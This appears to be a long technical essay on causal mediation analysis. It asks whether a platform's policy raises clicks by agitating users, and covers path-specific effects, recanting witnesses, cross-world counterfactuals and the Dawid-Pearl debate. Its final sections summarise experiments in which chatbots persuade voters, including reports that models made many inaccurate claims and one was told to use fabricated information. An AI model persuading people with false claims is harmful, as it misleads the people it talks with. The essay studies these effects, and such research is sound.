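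The assumption also favours finding a path through agitation. If agitation came first and nothing hidden affects both variables, any association between agitation and clicking among users shown the same feed must mean that agitation affects clicking. A regulator who assumed this would find that path on every platform whose agitated users click more often than its calm ones. One honest course is to state the assumption alongside the result. *Causal mediation pathways in continuous postprandial glucose monitoring*, which studies how insulin doses mediate the effect of meals on blood sugar, presents its estimates as adjusted associations that depend on a stated assumption. The platform's analyst could similarly report that, if nothing hidden affects both mood and clicking, 20 of the 32 points came through agitation.

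### Faithfulness

Methods that infer graphs from independences usually also assume faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel out. Suppose a new policy raised the click rate 10 points by agitating people and lowered it 10 points by showing them worse articles. The policy and clicking would then be independent although two causal paths connect them, which would violate faithfulness.

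It rules out none of the three models here, because the platform's record contains no independences to explain.

For a different record, faithfulness could matter a great deal and would need a better defence than usual. The standard defence, which Ibeling and Icard mention, is that for any given graph, exact cancellations have measure zero among the possible settings of its probabilities. That is reassuring only if nobody chose those settings to reach a target. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees in any weather, which makes the temperature look independent of both the weather and the heating. A company that adjusts its feed until engagement reaches a target could produce the same kind of cancellation. Near-cancellations are also a problem in practice because, as Ni points out, methods that work with limited data need the relevant associations to be well away from zero.

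### The form of the equations

Another approach restricts the equations. If each effect is a linear function of its causes plus independent, non-normal noise, the data can reveal the direction of an arrow.

Suppose that, among users on a single feed, agitation M is −2 or 2 with equal probability. Reading time is Y = M + N, where the noise N is −1 or 1 with equal probability and independent of M. Both M and Y are measured as differences from their averages, so Y is −3, −1, 1 or 3. Predicting Y from M leaves an error of −1 or 1, equally often at either level of agitation. In the reverse direction, the best linear prediction is M = 0.8Y, which leaves an error of −0.4 when Y is 3 and 1.2 when Y is 1. This error is uncorrelated with Y but completely determined by it. Only the true direction leaves an error that is independent of the supposed cause. If M and N were both normally distributed, the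 errors would be independent in both directions and would not reveal which direction is true.

The platform can't use this method on its record, which contains only yes-or-no variables. Ni shows that if we allow any function and any noise, a causal arrow in either direction can produce the same table of frequencies for categorical variables. He adds that some restrictions that help identify the direction when variables have several categories don't help when they have only two.

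An analyst might apply a common restriction for yes-or-no variables and assume that agitation multiplies the odds of clicking by the same factor on both feeds. On the old feed, the odds of clicking are 0.08/0.72 for calm users and 0.10/0.10 for agitated ones, a factor of 9. On the new feed, the factor is about 9.3. But the odds ratio is the same in both directions, so clicking multiplies the odds of agitation by the same two factors. Under this restriction, the analyst must therefore accept or reject Models 1 and 2 together.

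With finer measurements the method could be tried, but its equation would need support from psychology, and nothing we know about anger implies that an extra 10 points on a 100-point scale always adds the same amount of reading time. Another method assumes that every variable has the same amount of noise. As Ni warns, that assumption depends on the units, so it could hold when reading time is measured in minutes and fail when it is measured in seconds. In their basic form, both methods also assume there are no hidden common causes, which excludes Model 3 from the start.

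### Changes across several settings

Much recent work tries to infer causal structure from how data change between settings. The idea is that each equation in a causal model describes a separate mechanism, which can change while the others stay the same. If most changes affect few mechanisms, the right model should explain each change by altering the fewest mechanisms.

A single policy change isn't enough for this. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, divide the KL divergence between an old and a new distribution among the mechanisms that changed, but their method requires the causal graph as an input. We can apply it to the platform's divergence of 0.65 bits under two different graphs:

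| Graph | Change in what causes agitation | Change in what causes clicking |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.55 bits | 0.10 bits |
| Model 2 | 0.27 bits | 0.38 bits |

The graph determines which mechanism gets most of the responsibility. Both mechanisms change under either graph, so a preference for fewer changed mechanisms doesn't favour Model 1 or Model 2.

Data from another setting might distinguish the models. Suppose that on a public holiday, agitation on the new feed falls from 60% to 40% of users, while calm and agitated users still click 20% and 70% of the time. The overall click rate then falls from 50% to 40%. Model 1 requires only one change, in what causes agitation. Model 2 requires two, because the click rate falls and agitation also becomes rarer both among people who click (from 84% to 70%) and among those who don't (from 36% to 20%). Model 3 can explain the figures if a different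 mix of people uses the site on holidays, but that would normally also alter the click rates among calm and agitated users, and it would be a coincidence if both stayed the same. An analyst who assumes that few mechanisms change between settings would therefore conclude that agitation drives clicks.

In *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2026) use data from many settings to look for hidden common causes. When a hidden cause changes, the observed mechanisms of all the variables it affects normally appear to change together. Their algorithm therefore takes a causal graph of the measured variables, finds the settings in which each variable's mechanism differs, and checks whether the same settings come up for several variables. It performed well on simulated data and on measurements of signalling in cells. The researchers assume that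 mechanisms change independently of each other, and that each mechanism differs between fewer than half of all pairs of settings.

These assumptions are plausible in biology, where an experimenter can often target one feature at a time, but much less so for a feed. Even in Model 1, where nothing is hidden, the new policy changes both what agitates people and what makes them click. If the platform's other policy changes did the same, the two mechanisms would keep changing together, and the algorithm could falsely detect a hidden common cause. A holiday also gives people more free time, which may affect how much they click whatever their mood. The best candidates for sparse changes are small product tests that alter a single component, such as the wording of notifications, but even these require an argument that the wording affects only one mechanism.

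Other researchers keep the mechanisms fixed and let the noise vary between settings. In *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle*, Montagna (2025) proved that data from three settings can be enough to identify the whole causal graph, however many variables it has and however nonlinear its equations are. The amount of noise must differ enough between settings for a comparison of the distributions' curvature to reveal the graph. For the platform, this might mean comparing countries where people's moods vary by different amounts but respond to articles in the same way.

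The conditions for identification are demanding. The noise must be normally distributed, the equations must be smooth and invertible, and there must be no hidden common causes. The platform's yes-or-no variables violate the smoothness condition, and assuming no hidden common causes rules out Model 3 before the data are considered. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) also requires every noise term to vary in at least two additional settings, and leaves open what the data would identify if only some terms varied.

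### A preference for simpler models

An analyst who can't defend any of these assumptions might choose the simplest model that fits. Counting adjustable probabilities doesn't separate the three models, as we have seen, but one method in Ni's review instead chooses a graph with the fewest arrows. Models 1 and 2 have three arrows each, while Model 3 has four if we draw the hidden cause as a variable. If we follow Pearl and draw it as a double-headed arrow between agitation and clicking, Model 3 also has three.

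Another approach in the review limits how many values the unobserved noise can take. In Model 1, the cut-offs in the equations divide N_M into three ranges and N_Y into five, so there are 3 × 5 = 15 kinds of user. Model 2 also has 15, but Model 3 needs only six. An analyst who prefers the model with the fewest kinds of user would therefore choose Model 3 and clear the platform, even though someone who counts arrows to a hidden variable would reject that model.

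Preferring the simpler model would be easier to justify if we had reason to think that human behaviour has few causes. People probably differ in lasting ways that affect both their moods and their reading, and their moods probably affect their reading too. The true graph may well contain every arrow in Models 1 and 3, in which case the question is how strong each one is.

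## Models that no experiment can tell apart

An experiment that kept everyone calm on the new feed would distinguish Model 1 from Models 2 and 3. But Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) proved in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* that such experiments, however many we run, cannot settle every verdict about channels. They built two causal models that predict the same results for every experiment on their variables but differ in how much of an action's effect travels along one path.

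### Two models of a comment section

The construction has four yes-or-no variables: an action Z, an intermediate variable R, a delicate variable V and an outcome Y. Avin and colleagues don't say what these stand for, so we use our own example. Suppose a video site moves its comments from below the video to a side panel. Z is the layout a visitor sees (0 for old, 1 for new), which the site chooses by coin toss. R is whether the visitor reads the comments, V is whether they become agitated, and Y is whether they come back the next day.

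The comments are so unpleasant that everyone who reads them becomes agitated, and nobody else does. Agitated visitors always come back. So does anyone who has read the comments, because they want to see the replies. Everyone else comes back half the time. In equations:

V = R

Y = 1 if V = 1, or R = 1, or a fair coin lands heads, and 0 otherwise

Both models have the arrows Z → R, R → V, R → Y and V → Y. They differ only in how each visitor's reading depends on the layout. Each model has three equally common types of visitor, and the brackets give R under the old layout, then under the new one.

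| Share of visitors | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Reads only in the new layout (0,1) | Reads in both layouts (1,1) |
| 1/3 | Reads only in the old layout (1,0) | Reads only in the old layout (1,0) |
| 1/3 | Reads only in the old layout (1,0) | Reads in neither layout (0,0) |

In both models, two thirds of visitors read the comments in the old layout and one third read them in the new one. In the first model, the new layout changes whether each visitor reads them. In the second, it stops one third of visitors from reading them and doesn't affect the rest.

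An experimenter can set any of the four variables, alone or in combination. Setting R overrides the only equation that differs between the models. If the experimenter does not set R, the proportion of readers in each layout is the same in both models, and everything afterwards depends only on whether the visitor reads and on a coin flip independent of the visitor's type. Each row of the next table therefore holds for both models.

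| Experiment | Come back, old layout | Come back, new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Set only the layout | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| Also keep everyone calm | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| Also agitate everyone | 1 | 1 |
| Also stop everyone reading the comments | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Also make everyone read the comments | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, for example, the old layout gives 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6, and the new one gives 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

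Now suppose the site must not bring people back by agitating them. The forbidden path is Z → R → V → Y. We find the effect along this path alone by letting the new layout affect agitation while keeping the arrow R → Y at its old value. A visitor is then as agitated as they would be in the new layout and as interested in the replies as they would be in the old one. They are certain to come back if they would have read the comments in either layout, and otherwise they come back half the time.

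In the first model, every visitor reads the comments in one layout or the other, so everyone comes back. In the second, a third of visitors read them in neither, so the return rate is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. The return rate in the old layout is 5/6 in both models. The effect along the forbidden path is therefore 1 − 5/6 = 1/6 in the first model and 5/6 − 5/6 = 0 in the second. Under the path-specific rule with a threshold of zero, the new layout is unacceptable in the first model and acceptable in the second. (These figures come straight from the equations. A table of intermediate results in the paper prints the same label on all four of its rows.)

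The entire difference comes from the visitors in the first model who read the comments only in the new layout. In the old layout they come back half the time. If they were as agitated there as they are in the new layout, they would always come back, which adds 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The visitors who lose their agitation don't offset this, because they are still curious about the replies. So in the first model agitation makes people more likely to return to the site, even though the new layout reduces visits overall.

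### Three assumptions, three answers

Let s be the share of visitors who would read the comments in neither layout. The effect along the forbidden path is 1/6 − s/2. Experiments show that one third of visitors don't read the comments in the old layout and two thirds don't in the new one. These results are consistent with any s from 0 to 1/3, and the two models correspond to the two ends of that range.

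An analyst could fix the value of s by making an assumption about how individuals respond to the treatment. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, discuss two such assumptions for a similar graph. The first is that a person's response to one version of the treatment is independent of their response to the other version. The second is that a person's response to one version determines their response to the other. A third assumption, monotonicity, is that the treatment never pushes two people in opposite directions. For the comment section, these three assumptions give three different values of s.

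| Assumption | Share who read in neither layout | Effect along the forbidden path |
|---|---|---|
| The new layout never makes anyone start reading | 1/3 | 0 |
| Responses to the two layouts are independent | 2/9 | 1/18 |
| The response to one layout determines the response to the other | 0 | 1/6 |

The last assumption leads to the first model, because a fixed rule can turn two thirds of readers into one third only if everyone switches. Monotonicity leads to the second model. Some people may well notice a side panel who would never have scrolled down, so monotonicity could fail, even though it may seem the most natural of the three assumptions. All three fit every experiment in the table above. Robins and Richardson say there is "no empirical basis" for choosing between the two they discuss, and they advise against adopting either just to get an answer.

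### The recanting witness

Avin and colleagues also found a simple test for this kind of problem. Call an arrow open if it carries the new value of the action, and blocked if it keeps its baseline value. A path-specific effect has a "recanting witness" if the graph contains a variable W, other than the action itself, with all of these:

- an open path from the action to W
- an open path from W to the outcome
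- a blocked path from W to the outcome.

If there is a recanting witness, experiments can't determine the path-specific effect. If there isn't one, and each noise term enters only one equation, they can. (Farquhar and colleagues restate the test with a stray "no", which reverses its meaning: their version makes an effect impossible to determine when there is *no* such variable.)

In the comment section, the witness is R. Along the open path R → V → Y, each visitor must have read what they would read in the new layout, but along the blocked arrow R → Y, the same visitor must have read what they would read in the old one. Avin and colleagues compare this to a witness who changes their story. The calculation needs the proportion of visitors with each *pair* of responses, such as (0,1), but an experiment that shows each visitor one layout gives only the proportions for each response separately.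 The proof for other graphs works by finding the same kind of pair inside them.

In the paper's medical example, a small difference in the graph determines whether a question can be answered. AZT, an early AIDS drug, can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and severe headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Suppose that pneumonia, antibiotics, painkillers and AZT all affect survival directly, but headaches don't. A researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. The researcher can't answer this question because pneumonia is a recanting witness. It affects survival both directly, along an open path, and through antibiotics, along a blocked one. The same question about painkillers can be answered, since headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

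More generally, Avin and colleagues proved that experiments can determine a path-specific effect only if we can redefine it, without changing its value, so that every blocked arrow starts at the action. In the running case, the paths A → M → Y and A → Y separate at the policy, so there is no witness. The comment section example would have none either if the rule forbade all influence on return visits through the comments. It has one because the rule forbids influence through agitation but allows it through curiosity about the replies, and both paths begin with reading the comments.

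This makes detailed definitions of manipulation harder to apply. Suppose a company tests two versions of an advertisement and wants to know how much of the difference in sales comes from flattery and how much from evidence. Whether a person reads to the end affects both how flattered they feel and how much evidence they weigh. If the version affects who reads to the end, reading is a recanting witness. The test alone then can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of evidence, even though a careful definition of manipulation requires doing so.

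Systems that act repeatedly have a similar problem. Farquhar and colleagues use path-specific effects, and they point out that experiments can't identify these effects when they extend beyond a single step. On a news site, for example, today's recommendations may affect a reader's loyalty, and loyalty may affect tomorrow's clicks both directly and by changing the reader's preferences.

If every effect is linear, experiments can determine the effect along a path even when there is a recanting witness. The effect is then the product of the strengths of the path's arrows, which experiments can measure one at a time. The effects in the comment section aren't linear, because a second reason to come back has no effect on a visitor who already has one.

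### Mixing two worlds

Even without a recanting witness, the calculation depends on an assumption that no experiment can fully check. In Model 1, for example, the figure of 20 points through agitation relied on the assumption that the noise terms for agitation and clicking were independent.

Part of that assumption is testable. Suppose the platform could set people's moods as well as their feeds. It finds that on the old feed, users made calm click 10% of the time and users made agitated click 50% of the time. On the new feed, the rates are 20% and 70%. These rates match those of people who happened to be calm or agitated, so there would be no hidden common cause of mood and clicking on either feed.

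But the calculation also needs E[Y(1,M(0))], the click rate on the new feed if each user had their mood from the old one. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) calls Y(1,M(0)) a cross-world counterfactual because it gives the same variable, here the policy, two values at once. The platform has to show a user the old feed to learn their mood on it, and then it can't also show them the new feed in the same circumstances. Robins and Richardson note that one could observe Y(1,M(0)) by returning each person to their earlier state after the first observation, which is usually impossible.

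Computing the average therefore requires a cross-world assumption, here that a user's mood on the old feed is unrelated to how they would click on the new feed in a given mood. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, warn that an effect through a mediator may be identifiable under one causal model but not under another, even if the investigator controls the treatment.

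Such an assumption can fail even when neither group has a hidden common cause. Robins and colleagues describe a hypothetical study of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness that can damage some patients' sight by provoking an immune reaction. In a trial, the researchers assign the drug at random and provide a clinic that treats the reaction. Outside the trial, people decide whether to buy the drug and have no such clinic.

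Some people are more inclined than others to accept medical care. Outside the trial, this affects who takes the drug but has no other effect on their sight. Inside the trial, it affects who uses the clinic but not who gets the drug. So inclination doesn't confound the drug's effect on sight in either setting. But suppose we ask how well people would see if they had access to the clinic and took the drug only if they would have chosen it outside the trial. Their inclination would then affect both whether they take the drug and whether they use the clinic, so the cross-world assumption fails.

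Robins and Richardson worked out the range of values that E[Y(1,M(0))] can take without that assumption. For each mood, let p be the share of users in that mood on the old feed, and let q be the click rate if everyone were given the new feed and put in that mood. The share of users who have that mood on the old feed and would also click on the new feed if put in that mood is at least p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and q. Adding the lower bounds for the two moods gives the bottom of the range, and adding the upper bounds gives the top.

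For calm users, p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, so the share is between 0 and 0.2. For agitated users, p = 0.2 and q = 0.7, which gives the same range. E[Y(1,M(0))] is therefore between 0 and 0.40. The actual click rate on the new feed is 0.50, so between 10 and 50 points came through agitation. For the indirect effect on the old feed, the same method puts E[Y(0,M(1))] between 0.10 and 0.60, and the actual rate is 0.18.

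| Effect through agitation | With the cross-world assumption | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured on the old feed | 16 points | −8 to 42 points |
| Measured on the new feed | 20 points | 10 to 50 points |

The range for the old feed includes zero, so some models match Model 1 in every experiment on the policy and agitation but comply with the path-specific rule. On the new feed, the effect is at least 10 points whether or not we assume cross-world independence, so a critic who uses that comparison can reach a verdict without the assumption.

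### Should an untestable difference count?

The two models of the comment section make the same predictions, but the site breaks the path-specific rule in one and complies with it in the other. Whether a regulator should care which model is true depends on a long-running dispute about counterfactuals.

Dawid (2000), in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, objects that nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome or check the assumptions researchers make about it, although their conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He also proposes that models no observation can distinguish should lead to the same inference, a principle he calls Jeffreys's law. If we apply the law to the comment section, both models must receive the same verdict, so the path-specific rule is at fault. Dawid would choose between actions by comparing the distributions of outcomes each would produce, as in ordinary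 decision theory.

Dawid has kept to this position. His *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (2004) defends an account of causality without "distracting metaphysical inputs". He also submitted *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), which calls a proposal by Pearl and others for choosing individual patients' treatments "dangerously misguided".

Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied to Dawid that science is full of counterfactual claims. Ohm's law, for example, implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been if the current had been different, although nobody can measure the same resistor at two currents at once. Pearl also argued that a false assumption does no harm if the conclusion that depends on it has no practical consequences, and that any practical consequences would make the assumption testable.

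Their main example is aspirin. A randomised trial can answer "Will aspirin help my headache?" for an average person. The question "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" is about what would have happened without aspirin to someone who took it and recovered. According to Pearl, Dawid accepts that the second question is important but considers it untestable. Pearl proposes observing the same people through many headaches, assuming their characteristics don't change, to see whether those whom aspirin seemed to help once are more likely than average to benefit again.

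Suppose a visitor to the new layout reads the comments and becomes agitated. Whether the layout caused this is a question of the second kind. In the first model it did for every such visitor, because none of them would have read the comments in the old layout, while in the second model it did for none of them. If one of these visitors complained, the site's responsibility would depend on which model is true.

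Pearl's proposal might reveal the answer. The site could show each visitor the old layout one day and the new layout the next. If visitors' types are stable, nobody reads the comments on both days in the first model, while a third of visitors do in the second. The two models agree "on every experiment" only when each experiment puts each person in one set of conditions. But if a visitor's type depends on how bored they are that day and is drawn afresh for each visit, 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 of visitors read the comments on both days in either model, so repeated trials can't distinguish the models.

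In that case Pearl's dilemma doesn't hold either. A regulator who believes the first model fines the site, and one who believes the second doesn't. The fine is a practical consequence, but nothing the regulator could later observe would show whether it was deserved. Pearl's argument works for conclusions that guide predictions, because a bad prediction eventually fails, but a verdict about a past influence need not predict anything.

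Pearl also appeals to the law, citing a passage that Robins and colleagues repeat from a 1996 American appeals court decision, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*. The court said that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex and "everything else had been the same". In causal terms, the employer has discriminated if race has any direct effect on its action while qualifications stay as they are.

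The example shows that courts and ordinary people ask cross-world questions and expect answers. It is weaker evidence that they should ask questions nobody can test, because an investigator can run a test in the employer's case by sending the same application under a different name. There is no similar test for the visitor, since nobody can give them the agitation they would have felt in another layout while leaving everything else about their visit unchanged.

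Robins rejects part of Dawid's case too. In a comment printed after Pearl's *Comment* (2000), Robins and Greenland argued that researchers need counterfactuals, or something logically equivalent, to study observational data or trials in which people don't follow their assigned treatment. Robins and Richardson doubt cross-world assumptions in particular. They also think the line between testable and untestable claims is less sharp than a strict empiricist supposes. An experiment may be impossible or unethical, its participants may differ from the people of interest, and it may change more than the experimenter intended. They don't take a side on whether causation or manipulation is more basic, and they expect the debate to "run and run".

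Much of the disagreement depends on whether there is a fact about what a particular visitor would have done in the other layout. Someone who thinks there is can say that the site did wrong in one of the two models, even if nobody will ever find out which is true. Others will regard the two models as different descriptions of the same situation.

### The four rules under each position

The path rule and the controlled-effect rule each give the same verdict on both models of the comment section. Both graphs contain Z → R → V → Y, so the layout breaks the path rule. The new layout changes the return rate by −1/6 if everyone stays calm, which equals its total effect, but by 0 if everyone is agitated. Because the second value differs from the total effect, the layout also breaks the controlled-effect rule in both models. If the rule considers only the case where everyone is calm, the layout complies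 in both.

Whether the incentive rule distinguishes the two models depends on how we state it. A system rewarded for return visits would choose the old layout, which gives a reward of 5/6 rather than 2/3. In the first model, giving visitors the agitation they would have had under the new layout would raise this reward to 1, so the system has an instrumental control incentive over agitation. In the second model, the reward would stay at 5/6, so the system has no such incentive. The exact definition therefore depends on cross-world facts, just as the path-specific rule does. The graphical test for an incentive depends only on whether there is a path through agitation, so it gives the same answer in both models.

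| Rule | Dawid's position | Robins and Richardson's doubts | Pearl's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Usable if arrows describe experimental results | Usable | Usable |
| Controlled-effect | Usable | Usable | Usable |
| Path-specific | Not usable | Usable when the whole range gives one verdict | Meaningful, but may need more than experiments |
| Incentive | Only the graphical test is usable | Exact version usable when the whole range gives one verdict | Meaningful, but may need more than experiments |

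The condition on the path rule matters if a policy affects individuals in opposite ways. Suppose a new feed agitates half of the users who would have been calm and calms an equal number who would have been agitated. No experiment that shows each user one feed would reveal any effect on agitation. Pearl's account still includes an arrow from the policy to agitation because individual users respond to the policy, but on Dawid's view nothing observable requires that arrow.

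In 2006, Didelez and colleagues proposed a substitute for natural effects that avoids cross-world counterfactuals. As Robins and Richardson describe it, the experimenter gives everyone the new treatment and assigns the mediator at random, in the proportions that occur under the old treatment. If the platform's experiments came out as Model 1 predicts, the experimenter would show everyone the new feed and make a random 20% of them agitated. The overall click rate would be 30%, and the 12-point increase over the old rate would equal the natural direct effect in Model 1.

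But Robins and Richardson insist that this is a different quantity with the same name, and it isn't always defined. For it to be defined, Didelez and colleagues require that a lottery in the old proportions leave the old outcome unchanged. In the comment-section example, assigning agitation by lottery in the old layout would break its connection with reading the comments and raise the return rate from 5/6 to 17/18, so the quantity isn't defined there.

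A regulator who wants to avoid the dispute could use the controlled-effect rule, since everyone accepts the quantities it compares. But that rule can condemn a policy that agitates nobody. It also assumes that an experimenter can make people calm or agitated without changing anything else that affects whether they click, and Robins and Richardson point out that no experiment can verify this kind of assumption.

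## What evidence would show which channel was used

The platform has to run a different kind of experiment or defend a further assumption to find out whether agitation makes people click, as in Model 1, or has no effect on clicking, as in Models 2 and 3. Most of these experiments also need an assumption, but it is often easier to check than the absence of hidden common causes.

### Keeping everyone calm

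The most direct experiment compares the two feeds while keeping every user calm.

| | Clicks on the old feed | Clicks on the new feed | Effect of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Models 2 and 3 | 18% | 50% | 32 points |

In Model 1, calming everyone reduces the policy's effect from 32 points to 10. This 22-point drop isn't the part of the effect that came through agitation, because calming everyone also removes the agitation people would have felt on the old feed. The experiment helps by ruling out models, and the analyst can then calculate that part from the model that remains.

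An intervention that calms only some users would still distinguish Model 1 from Models 2 and 3. Suppose a breathing exercise before each visit prevents half of all cases of agitation, at random. In Model 1, the click rate would fall from 18% to 14% on the old feed and from 50% to 35% on the new one, so the policy's effect would be 21 points. In Models 2 and 3, the effect would still be 32 points.

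The exercise is the weak point because it might make people more patient or leave them less time to read, and either could change how much they click regardless of their mood. If Model 3 were true and the exercise used up time, the fall in clicks would look like evidence for Model 1. To guard against this, the platform could try several unrelated ways of calming people. If music, a breathing exercise and a short walk all reduced clicks in proportion to how well they calmed people, a shared side effect would be a less likely explanation.

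It is also unclear what setting a mood means, because a platform could prevent a user's anger, distract the user from it or help the user suppress it, and these may affect clicking differently. Robins and colleagues point out that for many mediators no well-defined intervention exists. They regard a counterfactual about a mediator as well defined only if some intervention could bring it about, though they note that Pearl may disagree.

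Beliefs are harder to set than moods. An experimenter can offer evidence, withhold it or lie, but can't directly remove a belief. To find out whether an advertisement sells a fund by convincing people that the fund is safe, the experimenter would have to keep some readers unconvinced. If the fund is safe, that may mean telling them something false. Rebutting the advertisement might also make them distrust the company, which would affect sales through a different channel.

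Some of these experiments would be wrong to run even if they worked. The opposite version of the calming experiment would deliberately upset people. Even the calming version would secretly change people's moods to study their behaviour, which is close to what the rule against agitation is meant to prevent. Asking for consent would solve that problem but could distort the results, since people who know that someone is managing their mood may pay more attention to what they click.

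### Splitting the policy into parts

Robins and colleagues propose changing the treatment instead of the mediator. They develop the idea from a smoking example similar to one of Pearl's. Suppose researchers have run a trial in which some smokers quit, and have recorded everyone's blood pressure and heart attacks. Suppose also that nicotine-free cigarettes will go on sale in a year, that nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other substances in smoke don't affect blood pressure. Someone who switches to the new cigarettes would then have a non-smoker's blood pressure but a smoker's other risks.

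Nobody can observe the cross-world quantity Y(1,M(0)) with ordinary cigarettes. Once nicotine-free cigarettes exist, researchers can measure it by giving them to a random group of smokers.

The platform might be able to do something similar. If its new policy consists of a better ranking of articles and more provocative headlines, the platform could randomly assign users to receive neither change, only the ranking, only the headlines, or both. We assume for now that each change acts on only one channel, so the ranking enters only the equation for clicks and the headlines enter only the equation for agitation.

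| | Neither | Ranking only | Headlines only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate, Model 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Click rate, Models 2 and 3 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Share agitated, Models 1 and 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Share agitated, Model 2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

In Model 1, both the new ranking and the new headlines raise clicks. The ranking-only group clicks at the rate people would on the new feed in their old moods, so agitation accounts for 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 of the click rate on the new feed. In Models 2 and 3, the ranking accounts for the entire rise in clicks, but the two models differ in what happens to mood. In Model 2, the extra clicks upset some people, so agitation rises to 34% even with the old headlines.

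The group that receives both changes should behave exactly like users of the new policy. If it doesn't, the policy must contain something else, such as more frequent notifications. Robins and colleagues mention a six-group version of the trial that adds the two original treatments as a check.

The four groups also test the standard way of calculating an indirect effect. From the original record, that method predicts that 30% of the ranking-only group will click. If 50% do, the prediction is wrong. No experiment on the policy and mood could have shown this without the split.

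#### Can the platform check that each part has one channel?

Provocative headlines might not work only by upsetting people. A headline that hides the point of a story can make a perfectly calm person curious. Robins and colleagues give two conditions, both of which the platform can check in the four groups:

- For a given set of headlines, changing the ranking doesn't change how many people become agitated.
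- Among people with the same ranking and the same mood, changing the headlines doesn't change how many click.

Both conditions hold in Model 1. In Model 2, the ranking changes agitation, so the first condition fails. In the six-type version of Model 3, calm users with the new ranking click 20% of the time if they have the new headlines and 50% if they have the old ones, so the second condition fails.

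However, a policy can pass both checks without raising clicks through agitation. Suppose the headlines make exactly the same people agitated and curious, and only curiosity makes them click. The figures for all four groups would be the same as in Model 1. The hidden-label construction also works here, with four labels per user instead of two. The claim that headlines affect clicks only through agitation therefore has to come from knowledge of people and headlines.

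Even without that claim, the trial shows which part of the policy brought in the clicks, and for some purposes that is enough. A regulator might object to provocative headlines whether they work through anger or curiosity. The platform could then comply by changing its headlines, which is easier than controlling what its users feel.

The method also requires a policy whose components can be separated, but a recommender trained as a single neural network may have no separate component for provocation. Sometimes relevance and provocation can't be separated in the articles themselves. For example, news that a local hospital is closing upsets the people who live nearby for the same reason it is relevant to them.

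### Experiments that vary facts, tone and personalisation

Researchers can separate the components of a chatbot's message more easily than those of a feed, because they can add or remove a component by instructing the model. In the experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain talked with one of 19 language models. Most of the participants discussed a political position that the model defended, and the researchers randomly assigned one of eight strategies to each of these persuasive conversations.

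Opinions moved by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale when the model was instructed only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.60 points when its instructions emphasised facts and evidence. Some psychological strategies, such as reframing the issue in moral terms, moved opinions less than the plain instruction did. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.43 points on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

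These results seem to favour the acceptable channel, in which people change their minds because of evidence, but the instruction to use facts changed both the number of claims and their accuracy. With this instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other strategies. Only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. The additional persuasion could therefore have come from true claims or from false ones.

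Hackenburg and colleagues tried to test whether inaccurate claims themselves made a model more persuasive by telling one model to use fabricated information. Its conversations were no more persuasive than those of the same model under the ordinary information strategy, which they take as some evidence that the inaccuracy was a by-product. The test is weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

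Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots that campaigned for candidates in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Among Canadian participants who talked with a chatbot supporting Pierre Poilievre, the share who said they would vote for him rose by 7.20 percentage points. The rise was 2.46 points when the researchers instructed the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence. For his opponent, Mark Carney, they found no significant difference between chatbots with and without this instruction.

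The Polish experiment also included versions without personalisation and without specific persuasion strategies. According to Science in Poland, removing facts reduced the persuasive effect there by 78%. Yet Lin and colleagues found no significant differences between any of the versions in how Polish participants said they would vote. A chatbot that can't use facts has to say something else instead, so these experiments compare facts with whatever replaced them. They don't show how persuasive the rest of the conversation would have been on its own.

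#### Amount and speed

If facts persuade people, a chatbot that can produce more of them should be more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI moved people's opinions more than elite competitive debaters did. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 and took about 95 seconds.

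The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching, using a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still had an advantage of 4.1 points. In another version of the experiment, they limited the AI to replies of about the same length and speed as the debaters', and its advantage fell to 0.0 points.

The limited AI kept people talking for as many turns as the unlimited one, so the unlimited AI's advantage didn't come from more turns. But the limit reduced the number of words, the room for facts and the speed of the replies together. A person might find a long, immediate answer impressive without weighing the evidence in it. To separate these channels, researchers would have to vary length, factual content and speed independently, for example by having the AI send long messages slowly or with few facts.

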